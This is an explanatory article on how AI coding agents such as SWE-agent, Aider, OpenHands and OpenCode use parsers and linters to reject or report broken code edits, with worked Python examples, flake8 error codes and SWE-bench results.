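# Syntax checks that reject broken code edits by AI coding agents

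## How coding agents edit files, and what a syntax check can detect

A coding agent is a language model that works on a code repository by repeatedly issuing commands and reading the results. Programmers use these agents to fix bugs, add features and run tests with little supervision. Agents often break the code they are editing, and often in trivial ways, such as adding a stray parenthesis or indenting a line one space too few. Some agents therefore use an automatic check that inspects every edit and rejects those that introduce such errors. The model then receives the error message and has to try again.

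Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) argued for this design in *SWE-agent*. Models can struggle to recover from a bad edit, so a check that catches the mistake at once should prevent an error cascade, a series of further errors caused by the first. Rejecting broken edits also leaves a cleaner record of the agent's work, and a reader of that record could mistake the effect of the check for self-monitoring, an agent's noticing of its own errors without a tool that points them out. Both effects depend on which errors the check can detect, which is easier to understand after seeing how agents edit files.

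### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, supplies its tools, runs its commands and formats the results. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes an agent as a model plus a harness.

On each turn, the model writes a sentence or two of reasoning, called a thought, and a command. The harness runs the command and adds its output to the conversation. The model then reads the conversation and writes the next thought and command, until it issues a command that ends the task or runs out of budget. Researchers call this pattern ReAct. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, found that seven of 13 open-source agents used it as their main control structure.

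The core of mini-SWE-agent, which is minimal by design at about 100 lines, sends the conversation to the model, runs the shell command that comes back, appends the output and repeats. The agent in *SWE-OPD* (2026) has a more typical set of tools, with a file editor, a shell and a command to finish. Each of its shell calls starts afresh, so a change of directory does not carry over to the next call, but changes to files do. A line that the agent breaks on turn 6 is still broken on turn 20 unless a command in between repairs it, and the model's only access to the file is the text that the harness returns.

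### Ways of changing a file

Take a Python file, `shop.py`, that contains this function among several others:

```python
def total(prices):
    result = 0
    for p in prices:
        result += p
    return result
```

A user reports that the function crashes when a price is missing. The agent decides to change the fourth line to `result += p or 0`, which counts a missing price as zero. It can make this change in several ways, each of which can fail differently.

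One is to replace a range of lines. The edit command that Yang and colleagues built takes a start line, an end line and the replacement text, so here the model would specify lines 4 to 4. If the model gives line 3 by mistake, the new line replaces the `for` line and is indented by eight spaces with no loop above it, so Python rejects the file. *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026), a study of output formats for code editing, found that language models have difficulty producing precise line numbers even when the code they are given is numbered.

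Most newer agents edit files by replacing an exact string instead of using line numbers. The model supplies the old text and its replacement, and the tool searches the file for the old text. Anthropic's *Text editor tool* requires the old text to match exactly, including whitespace and indentation, and many such tools also require it to occur only once. Five of the 13 agents in Rombaut's study use some version of this format. Rombaut attributes this convergence to the format being more reliable than line numbers. Mistral switched its agent, Vibe, to exact matching between April and July 2026, according to Barbaste and colleagues.

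Exact matching checks where an edit goes but not what it inserts. If the quoted text is not in the file, the tool returns an error and leaves the file unchanged. If the text is there, the tool replaces it. Anthropic's documentation illustrates the command with an edit that adds a missing colon to the end of a `for` line, but the same command would remove the colon if the two strings were swapped.

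Some tools relax the match so that a small error in the quoted text does not waste a turn. OpenCode, an open-source agent, tries nine progressively looser ways to find the old text. Aider, also open-source, can convert indentation into relative steps, so that a block of code still matches when the model has quoted it at the wrong depth. Indentation needs this care because it is part of Python's grammar.

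The model can also rewrite the whole file. Aider's *Editing format* describes this as the easiest format for a language model to use, but it consumes many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes, and that its users pay for) and limits how large a file the agent can edit. The model must also copy every unchanged line, and it may make a mistake in any of them.

Finally, the agent can edit through the shell, usually with `sed`, a standard Unix program that substitutes text. For the change above, the command would be `sed -i 's/result += p/result += p or 0/' shop.py`. It prints nothing, whether or not the pattern matches a line. If another function in the file contains `result += price`, the command also changes that line to `result += p or 0rice`, which is not valid Python. A tool that requires a unique match would have rejected this edit because the old text occurs twice. Yang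 and colleagues described shell edits as silent operations that may confuse a model. To reduce the confusion, SWE-agent gives the model a stock message that the command ran successfully and produced no output, but the message doesn't show whether or how the file changed.

Agents often have more than one of these methods. The agent in *Unlocking Model Potentials Through Adaptive Multi-Agent Scaffolding for Efficient Issue Resolution* (2026) can replace a line range, replace an exact string or apply a patch, which is a file that lists lines to remove and add. It also has a second line-range command that checks after the edit whether the file is still syntactically valid. This check is useful because none of the edit formats guarantees a valid file. However, a check built into one edit command does not inspect changes the agent makes with `sed`.

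### How one character disables a module

Suppose the agent's edit leaves the last line of the function with three spaces of indentation where it had four:

```python
def total(prices):
    result = 0
    for p in prices:
        result += p or 0
   return result
```

Python uses indentation to group lines, and three spaces match neither the function's outer level nor its body, so Python stops with an `IndentationError`. An extra closing parenthesis on the fourth line would also stop it, but with a `SyntaxError`.

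Python compiles a whole file before running any of it, so one line that it can't parse makes the other functions in `shop.py` unavailable along with `total`, even though the edit didn't change them. Any code that imports `shop.py` gets an error, and a module that imports it while loading fails too.

A test runner such as pytest has to load a test file before it can run any test inside. If the file imports from `shop.py` and `shop.py` contains a syntax error, the load fails and none of the file's tests run, including a test of how the shop prints currency symbols. A log in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows this kind of failure in a real project. The runner reported an `ImportError` while collecting one test file because a function name did not exist in the imported module. A syntax error in the module would stop the import at the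 same point.

This makes test results hard for an agent to interpret. Before the edit, one test failed, for the reason in the bug report. After it, every test that depends on `shop.py` fails, and the failures don't show whether `p or 0` was the right fix. The error message gives the file and line, which is enough for a model that reads it carefully, but one that focuses on the number of failures may start to rework a correct fix.

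### Four layers of error

A misplaced space is the shallowest kind of mistake. The same five lines can hold deeper ones, and different tools catch them.

| Layer | Example in `total` | Tool that detects it | Does the code have to run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text that does not parse | `return` indented by three spaces | Parser | No |
| Undefined name | `return results` | Linter | No |
| Mismatched types | `result = ""` at the start | Type checker | No, but it needs type information |
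| Wrong behaviour | `result = 1` at the start | Tests | Yes |

A parser checks the text of a file against the language's grammar and builds a tree of its structure. If parsing fails, it reports where it stopped. It needs only the file and usually takes a fraction of a second.

A linter is a program that inspects source code for errors without running it. It starts from the parser's tree and tracks which names the code has defined at each point. A linter reports an error in `return results` because the line is grammatical but `results` was never defined. Python would raise no error on import, because it looks the name up only when it reaches that line, so only the tests that call `total` would fail. A linter that reads a single file does not check that imported names exist, so it would have accepted the import that failed in OpenAI's log. Linters also report many harmless issues, such as unused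 imports and overlong lines, so anyone building a harness that rejects edits based on linter reports has to choose which reports count.

Type checkers also check whether values fit the operations applied to them. If `result` starts as an empty piece of text, adding a number to it will crash the program. A type checker can detect this without running the code if type information shows that `prices` holds numbers. That information is optional in Python, and much existing code omits it.

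If `result` starts at 1, every total is too high by one, but the file parses, every name is defined and the types agree. Only a person who knows what the function is for, or a test written with that knowledge, can catch the error. Indentation errors can also pass these checks. With eight spaces before `return`, the function is valid Python but returns after the first price. A parser accepts this mistake but would reject a `return` indented by three spaces, which does less harm to anyone who uses the function.

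A syntax check in a coding agent normally covers the first layer and some of the second, so it needs little enough compute to run after every edit. A pass therefore means only that the file will load and perhaps that its names are defined.

Parsers, linters and compilers report problems in messages called diagnostics, which give the type of error, its location and usually a short explanation. A harness can act on them in two ways. A blocking check, such as SWE-agent's, undoes or refuses an edit that fails, so the broken version never stays in the repository. An advisory check leaves the edit in place and reports the diagnostics to the agent, which may repair the error immediately, later or not at all. Because a blocking check requires the file to pass after every edit, it limits the order in which the agent can make changes. A programmer might write a line that uses a library and then add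 the import, but a blocking check that looks for undefined names would reject the first edit, so the agent has to add the import first.

Below, "failed edit" means an edit that a check rejected because of a listed linter error. The term excludes exact-string edits whose search string had no match, because the tool never produced a changed file to check.

### SWE-bench and the resolve rate

To find out whether any of this helps, researchers need tasks with a clear measure of success, and most have used SWE-bench. To build it, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) began with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects. They selected those that maintainers had accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests before and after each change and kept only the 2,294 tasks in which at least one test went from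 failing to passing.

In each task the agent gets the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix. The repositories average 438,000 lines of code, while the original fixes edited about 33 lines on average. The agent submits a patch, and the evaluators run two groups of tests that the agent does not see. The first group failed before the original fix and passed after it, so these tests check whether the patch solves the issue. The second group passed both before and after, so these tests check whether the patch has broken something else. The task counts as resolved only if the patch applies and every test passes, and the resolve rate is the share of tasks resolved.

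This scoring gives no partial credit, so one syntax error can fail the whole task. An agent can understand the bug and write the right correction, but if a stray parenthesis elsewhere in the file keeps the module from loading, the second group of tests fails along with the first.

Running all 2,294 tasks is expensive, so much research uses a subset. SWE-bench Lite has 300 tasks that Jimenez and colleagues selected to be more self-contained, with a focus on bug fixes. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks that passed a quality review. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 of the original tasks, with three developers judging each one. They looked for issue descriptions too vague to act on and for tests that would reject a correct solution, and the review removed 68.3% of the screened tasks. By default, the SWE-bench site now compares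 models on Verified in the mini-SWE-agent environment, where the agent has a shell but no edit command.

In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on Verified. An audit of 138 tasks that one of its models often failed had found material faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, and every leading model that the company examined could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions from memory. These problems weaken claims about a model's capability more than they weaken comparisons of one agent with and without a syntax check. They can still hide part of any real difference the check makes, because a task that is impossible, or that the model has memorised, will tend to have the same result with or without it.

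A comparison of that kind is an ablation, an experiment that removes one component of a system and measures the change. For a syntax check, it means running the same model with the same tools on the same tasks, with and without the check. Comparing two different agents doesn't isolate the check's effect because, as Rombaut points out, their published scores usually come from different models as well, and the model matters more than the software around it. Even a clean ablation can't reliably detect small effects. One task on Lite changes the score by a third of a percentage point, and a model's output varies from run to run, so a gap of a few tasks can arise by chance.

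## How SWE-agent refuses a broken edit

While developing SWE-agent, Yang and colleagues noticed that models often got stuck repeatedly editing the same few lines, usually because an earlier edit had introduced a syntax error. So they built a linter into the edit command. They compare it to the syntax highlighting that helps programmers spot mistakes in a code editor. Unlike highlighting, which lets a programmer keep typing while the code is broken, SWE-agent's check rejects the broken edit.

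### The procedure

To change a file, the model first opens it in SWE-agent's file viewer, which shows up to 100 numbered lines at a time, and then issues the line-range `edit` command. The harness processes the command in four steps:

1. It replaces the given lines in the file.
2. If the file is a Python file, it runs flake8, a widely used Python linter, on the whole file.
3. If flake8 prints nothing, the harness keeps the edit and shows the model the updated file, centred on the changed lines.
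4. If flake8 prints anything, the harness restores the previous version of the file and sends the model an error message.

The linter command is one line, in which `CODES` stands here for a list of error codes:

```
flake8 --isolated --select=CODES "$CURRENT_FILE" 2>&1
```

The `--isolated` option makes flake8 ignore any settings file in the repository, so the same rules apply to every project. `--select` limits the report to eight error codes, which leaves out flake8's many warnings about style and unused code. flake8 checks only `$CURRENT_FILE`, the file open in the viewer, so an edit that breaks code elsewhere in the repository passes. The `2>&1` at the end adds flake8's own failure messages to its output, so the harness would also refuse the edit if flake8 crashed.

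The check also covers files that the agent creates, because SWE-agent's `create` command makes an empty file, which the model then fills with `edit`. A script that the model writes to reproduce a bug must pass the same check as a change to the project's own code. Such scripts are common. In the runs that solved their task, the most frequent pattern of commands was to create a file, edit it and run it with Python.

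### The eight error codes

Flake8 bundles several older tools. Codes starting with F come from Pyflakes, which looks for likely bugs. Most E codes come from pycodestyle, which checks Python code layout and groups its codes by subject, with indentation in the 100s and syntax errors in the 900s. The table shows how each code could arise in the `total` function from the previous section or in the file around it. The meanings of the F codes and E999 come from Flake8's *Error / Violation Codes*.

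| Code | Meaning | Example in `shop.py` | Does Python load the file? |
|---|---|---|---|
| E999 | The file does not parse | `return` has three spaces of indentation | No |
| E902 | Flake8 cannot read the file | The file is missing | No |
| E112 | An indented block is missing | `result += p` is level with the `for` line above it | No |
| E113 | A line has unexpected indentation | The `for` line is deeper than `result = 0` above it | No |
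| E111 | Indentation is not a multiple of four spaces | The whole body of `total` has two spaces | Yes |
| F831 | Two arguments of a function share a name | `def total(prices, prices):` | No |
| F821 | The code uses an undefined name | `return results` | Yes |
| F822 | The module's list of exported names, `__all__`, contains an undefined name | `__all__ = ["totals"]` | Yes |

The project's own summary, SWE-agent's *Agent Computer Interface (ACI)*, describes the check as stopping edits that leave the code syntactically incorrect. But the list of codes also includes F821 and F822, which flag undefined names that a parser alone would accept. The problem F822 flags shows up only when another module imports everything on the export list.

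E111 isn't a syntax error either, but it alone is enough for SWE-agent to undo an edit. Python accepts any depth of indentation as long as it is consistent, so a function with a two-space body runs normally. The developers of the phone operating system Sailfish OS ignore E111 in their linting script, *run flake8*, which lists it among the "less-important warnings".

A file with an E112 or E113 error won't parse, so E999 would catch it too, but the narrower codes describe the mistake more precisely. F831 catches repeated arguments, which E999 misses. Flake8 reports E999 only when it can't build the file's syntax tree, and Python detects a repeated argument only after building the tree.

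Flake8 needs the syntax tree to look for undefined names, so it can't find them until the code parses. If an edit contains both an extra parenthesis and a misspelled variable, flake8 reports only the syntax error at first. When the model removes the parenthesis and tries again, flake8 reports the variable, and SWE-agent refuses the second attempt too.

### Files that already contain errors

Under this procedure, any listed error in the file counts against the latest edit. This is fair only if the file had no such errors before the edit. Yang and colleagues explicitly assume that the code in each benchmark task is well-formed, and they call this assumption "fair and verified" because maintainers should only publish code that compiles.

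However, code can compile and still contain E111, F821 or F822 errors. A project that indents by two spaces would trigger E111 in nearly every file. Working code can also contain undefined names. A library that once supported Python 2 may still mention `unicode`, a name that Python 3 lacks, in a branch that Python 3 never runs. Other programs define names at runtime in ways a linter can't follow. Many projects list these exceptions in their flake8 settings, but `--isolated` makes flake8 ignore those settings.

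A single old error in a file can make the harness reject a correct edit. Suppose line 40 of `shop.py` already contains an undefined name, and the agent correctly changes line 4 to `result += p or 0`. Flake8 reports the error on line 40, the harness undoes the change to line 4, and the model receives a message that wrongly attributes the error to its edit. If line 400 also contains an old error, the agent can't fix only line 40, because the harness would reject that edit for the error on line 400. To pass, an edit would have to rewrite both lines and everything between them.

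An agent can also cause this problem itself, because changes made with `sed` bypass the check. A faulty `sed` command can leave an error that blocks the next `edit`, even one in a distant part of the file.

In June 2024 the developers released version 0.6.1 of SWE-agent (2024), which fixed a bug that had stopped the agent from editing files that already had linter errors.

Later versions compare the errors before and after each edit. The developer Truong Phung (2026) quotes the relevant code in *SWE-agent — Deep Dive & Build-Your-Own Guide*. The edit tool runs flake8, applies the edit, runs flake8 again and discounts the errors that were already there. To match old errors with new ones, it has to allow for lines that the edit has moved. If an edit replaces lines *a* to *b* with *k* new lines, everything below line *b* moves by

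*d* = *k* − (*b* − *a* + 1)

lines. The tool expects an old error above line *a* to stay where it was, and an old error on a line *n* below *b* to reappear on line *n* + *d*. It drops old errors between *a* and *b* from the list, because the model has just rewritten those lines and is responsible for what they now contain. Any error in the second report that isn't on the adjusted list counts as new, and a single new error is enough to undo the edit.

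In the example above, suppose the agent replaces line 4 with three lines. Then *d* = 3 − 1 = 2, so the tool looks for the old error from line 40 on line 42, finds it there and keeps the edit. If the agent instead rewrote line 40 and left the undefined name in place, the tool would treat the error as new and refuse the edit.

The comparison works well for undefined names but less well for old syntax errors. Python's parser normally stops at the first error, so flake8 can't report anything that depends on parsing the rest. Suppose a file has syntax errors on lines 10 and 50. When the agent repairs line 10, flake8 reports the error on line 50 for the first time. Under the code Phung quotes, the tool would count this as a new error and undo the repair. While the error on line 10 remains, the agent can also add an undefined name further down without triggering a refusal. Such a file is more likely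 to come from a bad shell edit by the agent than from the maintainers, who rarely publish files that don't parse.

### What the model sees after a refusal

Yang and colleagues illustrate a refusal with an edit to pvlib, a Python library for simulating solar power systems. The file `modelchain.py` defines a function called `basic_chain`, whose long list of arguments runs over several lines. The model rewrote part of this list and left out line 70:

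```diff
 surface_tilt=None, surface_azimuth=None,
-orientation_strategy=None,
 transposition_model='haydavies',
```

The shortened list is valid Python, but the function body still uses `orientation_strategy` in two places, and without the argument that name is undefined. Flake8 therefore reports F821 twice, and the harness restores the missing line. Without the check, the module would have loaded normally, and the mistake would have caused an error only when a call to `basic_chain` reached one of those two places.

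The error message the model receives has three parts. The first is a sentence about "new syntax error(s)" from the edit, followed by flake8's diagnostics, although both errors in this case are undefined names. The second is a snippet of the file as it would have looked with the edit, and the third is the same part of the original file. Both snippets are short, and the one with the edit shows ten lines of a file of about 1,900.

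During development, Yang and colleagues tried leaving out parts of the message. Without the error type, the model might misdiagnose its mistake. Without the snippet of the edited version, it more often repeated the same command. Without the original code, it had to rely on a view of the file from several turns earlier, and it sometimes based its next edit on the rejected version because that text was more recent.

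The pvlib example shows why this last mistake matters when an agent edits by line number. `transposition_model` is on line 70 in the rejected version but on line 71 in the real file, where line 70 holds `orientation_strategy`. A model that took its line numbers from the rejected version and tried to change `transposition_model` would overwrite `orientation_strategy`, the argument it had just failed to remove. The message ends with the original code, so the most recent text in the conversation is the correct version.

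The original snippet also helps because SWE-agent keeps only the last five command outputs in full and collapses each older one to a single line. After five refusals in a row, a model without that snippet would have to reopen the file to see the code it actually contains.

Yang and colleagues made these observations during the design stage, while studying the agent's behaviour on a small set of hand-picked development tasks. The observations are good reasons to include all three parts, but they do not measure how much each part helps.

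Phung also quotes a later version of the message, which ends more forcefully, with a statement that the changes have not been applied and an instruction, partly in capitals, not to run the same command again. According to Phung, the developers added this ending because agents often repeated a failed edit unchanged. The original documentation for `edit`, which the model reads at the start of a run, already contained a milder warning that the same command would return the same error.

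### The cost of a fixed order

In the pvlib example, the model may have dropped the argument by accident or on purpose, and Flake8's output is the same either way. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this drawback, which forces the agent to make some legitimate changes in a particular order.

To remove `orientation_strategy` deliberately, the agent can either delete the argument and every use of it in a single edit, or remove the uses first and the argument last. The second approach works because an unused argument is not one of the listed errors, so the file passes after every step. Yang and colleagues consider this approach necessary here because the snippet is too short to show the whole function. To make the change in one edit, the model would have to replace lines it could not see.

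Under SWE-agent's check, the agent must define a name before using it and remove every use before deleting the definition. Many programmers would instead change the argument list first and then work through the resulting errors, but the check would reject that first edit.

Renaming an argument combines both constraints. Without a check, an agent could change the argument list and then each of the *n* places that use the argument, which takes *n* + 1 edits. With the check, it can add the new name alongside the old one, switch the *n* uses over and then delete the old name, which takes *n* + 2. A model that plans this sequence in advance needs only one extra edit, but a model that doesn't plan is set back further, because each refusal uses up a turn and adds another error message to the conversation.

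Some changes have no valid intermediate step. To put existing code inside a `try` block, which catches errors while the program runs, an agent has to add a `try:` line above the code, indent every line of it and add an `except` clause below. If the agent adds only the `try:` line, the file doesn't parse. The agent has to replace the whole passage at once or build a complete new version beside the old one. If the passage is long, the agent has to retype many lines that were already correct, and it could make a mistake in any of them.

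The order of edits matters only within one file. An agent can delete a function that ten other modules import, and the edit passes if the file that contained the function has no listed errors. The check can therefore reject a temporary inconsistency within a file, even if the agent is about to fix it, but it doesn't catch lasting inconsistencies between files.

Yang and colleagues call restrictions of this kind guardrails. They propose deciding whether to add one by weighing how well it reduces models' common errors against how much it hampers the way models prefer to work. In their ablation, SWE-agent solved 3 percentage points more of SWE-bench Lite with the check than without it. This difference includes both the benefit of the check and any hindrance from the order it forced the agent to work in.

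The answer to this test can change as models improve, because a model that rarely misplaces a parenthesis gains little from the check but still has to follow the same order. According to Phung, SWE-agent's default configuration since version 1.0 has used an exact-string edit tool modelled on Anthropic's, and the original line-range editor with flake8 remains available as a separate component. SWE-agent's developers explain in the documentation for the shell-only mini-SWE-agent that much of their 2024 emphasis on special tools is no longer necessary for a useful agent, because language models have become more capable. That judgement covers all the tools, including the file viewer and the search commands, so it doesn't establish whether a check on edits would still help a current model.

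## Reporting errors instead of refusing edits: Aider, OpenHands and later agents

SWE-agent restores the previous version of a file when an edit fails its check. Aider and OpenCode check for many of the same errors but keep the edit, so the agent continues with a possibly broken file and a list of the errors found. OpenHands at first rejected edits much as SWE-agent does, but later made linting an option that is off by default.

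Anyone who designs such a check must also decide whether the harness sends the diagnostics to the model or to a person, whether it reports every error in the file or only the new ones, and whether it limits the model's repair attempts.

| | SWE-agent (2024) | Aider | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the harness keep an edit that has errors? | No | Yes, and commits it to git | Yes |
| Who sees the diagnostics? | The model | The user, then the model if the user agrees to a fix | The model |
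| Does the harness separate old errors from new ones? | Not at first, but later versions do | No | No |
| What limits the retries? | Nothing in the check itself | Three rounds per user message | Nothing in the check itself |

### Aider's linter

Aider works as a chat with a programmer. The user asks for a change, and the model replies in ordinary text that contains edit blocks, each with some old code and its replacement. Chimera's *Aider*, a set of notes on Aider's source code from a project that imitates the control loops of several agents, lists what the harness does with each reply:

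1. It applies the edit blocks.
2. It commits the changed files to git.
3. It runs the linter on them.
4. It runs shell commands that the model suggested.
5. It runs the project's tests, if the user has set this up.

Aider commits an edit before running the linter, so a version with a syntax error can enter the project's history. Chimera describes these commits as Aider's safety mechanism, because the user can discard the latest one with the command `/undo`. SWE-agent's harness automatically restores the last good version, whereas in Aider the user decides whether to undo an edit.

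Aider runs the linter once per reply, after applying all the edit blocks. This avoids much of the ordering problem that SWE-agent's check creates. To delete `orientation_strategy` from pvlib, the model can send three edit blocks in one reply, one for the argument list and two for the places that use the argument, and the linter checks only the result. The model can see all three places because Aider includes the full text of the files under discussion in the conversation, while SWE-agent's viewer shows only part of a long file.

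Aider runs its linter by default whenever it edits a file, according to its *Supported languages* page. The linter has three stages, which OpenOxide's *LSP Diagnostics* traces through the source code of one version of Aider. OpenOxide is a project planning its own coding agent, and its page compares how Aider, Codex and OpenCode handle errors after an edit.

The first stage uses tree-sitter, a parsing library with grammars for many programming languages. Unlike Python's own parser, tree-sitter continues past the first error. It builds a tree for the whole file and marks where the text doesn't fit the grammar. An ERROR node covers text that the parser could not place, such as an extra closing parenthesis. A MISSING node stands for a symbol that the parser had to assume to continue, such as a closing parenthesis that the model left out. Aider collects every node of both kinds, so a single report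 can include separate syntax errors on lines 10 and 50.

This stage needs only a language's grammar, so it is easy to extend. According to the release notes on NewReleases, one release added linter support for 130 languages by adopting a package of ready-made parsers. If Aider does not recognise a file's language, or has no parser for it, the function returns no result and the file counts as clean.

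A grammar can also produce errors on valid code. Aider switched off its built-in linter for TypeScript in version 0.55.0, and the release notes give no reason. A false alarm from an advisory check wastes a repair attempt, but a blocking check that doesn't separate old errors from new ones would reject every edit to the file until the agent removed the line that caused the false alarm.

For Python files, Aider adds a second stage that compiles the code without running it. The compiler catches errors that Tree-sitter's looser Python grammar accepts, such as a `return` statement outside any function or a function with two arguments of the same name.

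The third stage runs Flake8 with its own short list of codes:

```
flake8 --select=E9,F821,F823,F831,F406,F407,F701,F702,F704,F706
```

This list shares E9 (the group that contains E999 and E902), F821 and F831 with SWE-agent's. It omits E111, so a function indented by two spaces passes, and F822, so a wrong name in a module's export list passes too. The F4 and F7 codes cover misplaced statements, such as a `break` outside a loop or an `import *` inside a function, all of which Python's compiler already rejects. Flake8 mainly adds to the first two stages by checking for undefined names (F821) and for local variables that a function reads before assigning them (F823).

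### From diagnostics to a repair

Language models do not always connect a line number with the code on that line, so Aider prints the surrounding code along with the error message. It uses the syntax tree to choose which lines to print. *How aider scored SOTA 26.3% on SWE Bench Lite* (Aider, 2024) gives an example with an undefined name on line 23, inside a method that starts on line 19 of a class that starts on line 6. Aider prints Flake8's message, the line that opens the class, and the method's code with a solid bar next to line 23. It omits the 12 lines between the class's opening line and the method, but the model can still see which class and method contain the error.

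Aider saves the broken edit to the file, so its error report needs only one snippet, whereas SWE-agent rejects the edit and has to show both the rejected code and the original. The line numbers in Aider's diagnostics also match the file on disk, so the model can't be misled by the text of an edit that was never applied.

After the report, Aider prompts the user to confirm whether it should attempt a fix. If the user agrees, Aider sends the report to the model as the next message, and the model returns new edit blocks, which go through the same steps. Each such round is called a "reflection" in Aider's code, and Aider allows three before returning control to the user. Lint errors and test failures count toward the same limit, so a model that uses two reflections to fix an unclosed parenthesis has one left for a failing test. When the limit is reached, the last version stays in the file whether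 or not it parses.

Aider sends lint errors to the model before running any tests, so the model doesn't receive a long list of test failures caused by one stray character.

Aider limited retries before it had a linter. Its *Release history* dates the limit to version 0.7.0, when it applied to replies whose edits the harness could not read. Chimera's imitation of Aider has a lower limit of two rounds of lint fixes. Unlike Aider, it starts them without asking anyone, and it adds an instruction not to change what the code does.

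Aider lints the whole file without comparing it to the version before the edit. If line 40 of `shop.py` already had an undefined name, that error will appear in the report after a correct change to line 4. The correct change stays, which is a much better outcome than SWE-agent's original check would have given. But the model may use a round on the old error, and if it "fixes" line 40, the final patch contains a change that nobody asked for. In a chat, the user can refuse Aider's offer to fix the error, but nobody is there to refuse it when an agent runs unattended.

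### Aider's 2024 benchmark harness

To run Aider on SWE-bench Lite, its developers had to replace the user with a program. The program opened each task's repository, pasted in the issue text as the first chat message and accepted every suggestion Aider made, including each offer to fix lint errors. The program also used the linter to decide whether to keep a solution.

When Aider finishes, it reports whether it could apply all the edits, whether lint errors remain and whether tests still fail. The harness counted a solution as plausible if all the edits had been applied and no lint errors or failing tests remained. These tests were the ones already in the repository and any that Aider had written. Neither Aider nor the harness had access to the hidden tests that decide the score.

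If a solution was not plausible, the harness threw it away and started again with a fresh copy of the repository. It alternated between two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, and gave each up to three attempts. The published pseudo-code is a double loop over attempts and models that returns the first plausible set of changes (Aider, 2024). Aider keeps every edit and reports the errors during an attempt, but the harness discards the whole attempt if an error remains unresolved, which is close to a blocking check.

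Some tasks never produced a plausible solution, in part because some repositories had lint or test errors before Aider touched them. The harness then chose among the six attempts by a fixed order of preference:

1. Aider applied all the edits, and the linter found nothing.
2. Aider applied some of the edits, and the linter found nothing.
3. Aider applied all the edits, but lint errors remained.
4. Aider applied some of the edits, and lint errors remained.

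Aider's summary describes this as choosing the attempt with the fewest problems, but the detailed rule doesn't use the test results. It also ranks an incomplete change that lints cleanly above a complete one that doesn't. This ranking suits SWE-bench's all-or-nothing scoring, because one syntax error can fail the task, but an incomplete change is unlikely to resolve the issue either.

Aider reported how many solutions came from each attempt and how many of them passed the hidden tests.

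| Attempt | Model | Solutions counted as plausible | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o | 208 | 61 | 29% |
| 2 | Claude 3 Opus | 49 | 10 | 20% |
| 3 | GPT-4o | 20 | 3 | 15% |
| 4 | Claude 3 Opus | 9 | 2 | 22% |
| 5 | GPT-4o | 11 | 2 | 18% |
| 6 | Claude 3 Opus | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| All | | 300 | 79 | 26% |

About one solution in four was correct. The true figure for plausible solutions is probably somewhat higher, because the count wrongly includes all 300 tasks. According to Aider, some tasks had no plausible solution and went to the fallback. The share of plausible solutions that came from the first two attempts is also inconsistent, at about 75% in Aider's text and 86% in the table.

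Even allowing generously for this, most solutions that had no edit or lint errors and passed the existing tests did not fix the bug. At face value, the first row means that the harness accepted 147 wrong solutions on the first attempt and did not try again. Some of these solutions may have edited the wrong file. Aider identified the file that the original fix had changed in only 70.3% of the tasks, and a linter cannot detect that a well-formed edit belongs in another file.

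Retries raised the share of tasks resolved from 20.3% with a single GPT-4o attempt to 25.0% with repeated GPT-4o attempts, and to 26.3% when attempts alternated between the two models. These gains come from the whole procedure, including the test runs and the advantage of several tries, and there was no run with the linter off to isolate its effect. The comparison with SWE-agent, which resolved 18.0% with GPT-4 on the same chart, doesn't isolate it either, because the two agents used different models and Aider had a retry loop and a command for running each project's tests.

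### How OpenHands moved away from refusals

OpenHands, an open-source coding agent originally called OpenDevin, at first refused broken edits, like SWE-agent. Its early agent edited files by calling a Python function, `edit_file`, with a start line, an end line and the new content. The function linted the result and rejected the edit if it found errors.

The refusal message can still be read in *Aider-inspired linting functionality*, a discussion opened by the developer neubig (2024). It follows SWE-agent's wording closely, including the instruction, partly in capitals, not to run the same command again. Where SWE-agent's message shows a snippet of the original code, the example in the discussion has a line that repeats the faulty code.

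neubig called the existing linting "rudimentary" in June 2024 and pointed to two advantages of Aider's: it covered many languages through tree-sitter, and it turned the linter's output into a better prompt. Another contributor, jeremi, suggested using pre-commit instead, a program that runs whatever linters a project has configured. This would have respected each project's own rules, which SWE-agent's `--isolated` option deliberately ignores. jeremi also saw the drawback, which was the time needed to set up linters for every language in advance. neubig liked the idea, but the developers merged a version of Aider's linter on 19 July 2024. Their changes to it included stopping the Python checks at the first linter that found an error, so that the model would receive one report at a time.

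OpenDevin thus adopted Aider's way of finding errors but not its way of responding to them. During the integration, a contributor tested the new linter on a Ruby file, and the harness still refused the edit. The same parser can be used to block edits or only to report errors, but blocking needs better diagnostics because the model must work out what to change from them alone. The diagnostics for that Ruby file gave the line number as 0. Python edits, which had more specific checks, went more smoothly in the same contributor's tests.

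OpenHands later put linting in its own module. According to the documentation by All Hands AI, the company behind the agent, each language's linter derives from a base class and specifies which file extensions it handles. Its `lint` function takes the path of one file and returns a list of errors, which the module can print with three lines of context on each side. Because the function receives just one file, only the code that calls it can separate new errors from old ones.

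By then linting had also stopped being automatic. OpenHands' *Configuration Options* page for V0, the agent's first generation, lists a setting called `enable_auto_lint`, which turns on linting after an edit and is off by default. Unless a user changed that setting, V0 therefore did not run the check that its predecessor had applied to every edit.

The second generation, V1, is a rewrite. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025) explains that much of V0's architecture dated from the project's first weeks, before models could call tools through a structured interface. `edit_file` came from that period, since the model called it by writing Python code that the harness ran in an interactive session. V1 has no such session. Its default tools are a terminal, a file editor, a task tracker and a browser, according to *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), which examined the code as of 9 July 2026.

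None of these is a linter. The package that held both the V0 editor and the linting module is now archived. OpenHands left a notice there that the file editor has moved to V1, but the notice does not mention the linter. An OpenHands agent with the default tools can still find a syntax error if it decides to run the code or a linter in the terminal.

### Language-server diagnostics

OpenCode checks more than Aider does. It relies on language servers, the programs that code editors run in the background to underline mistakes as a programmer types. Editors and servers communicate through the standard Language Server Protocol, so one server can work with many editors. OpenOxide counted more than 30 servers in OpenCode's configuration, and OpenCode downloads a server if the machine doesn't have it.

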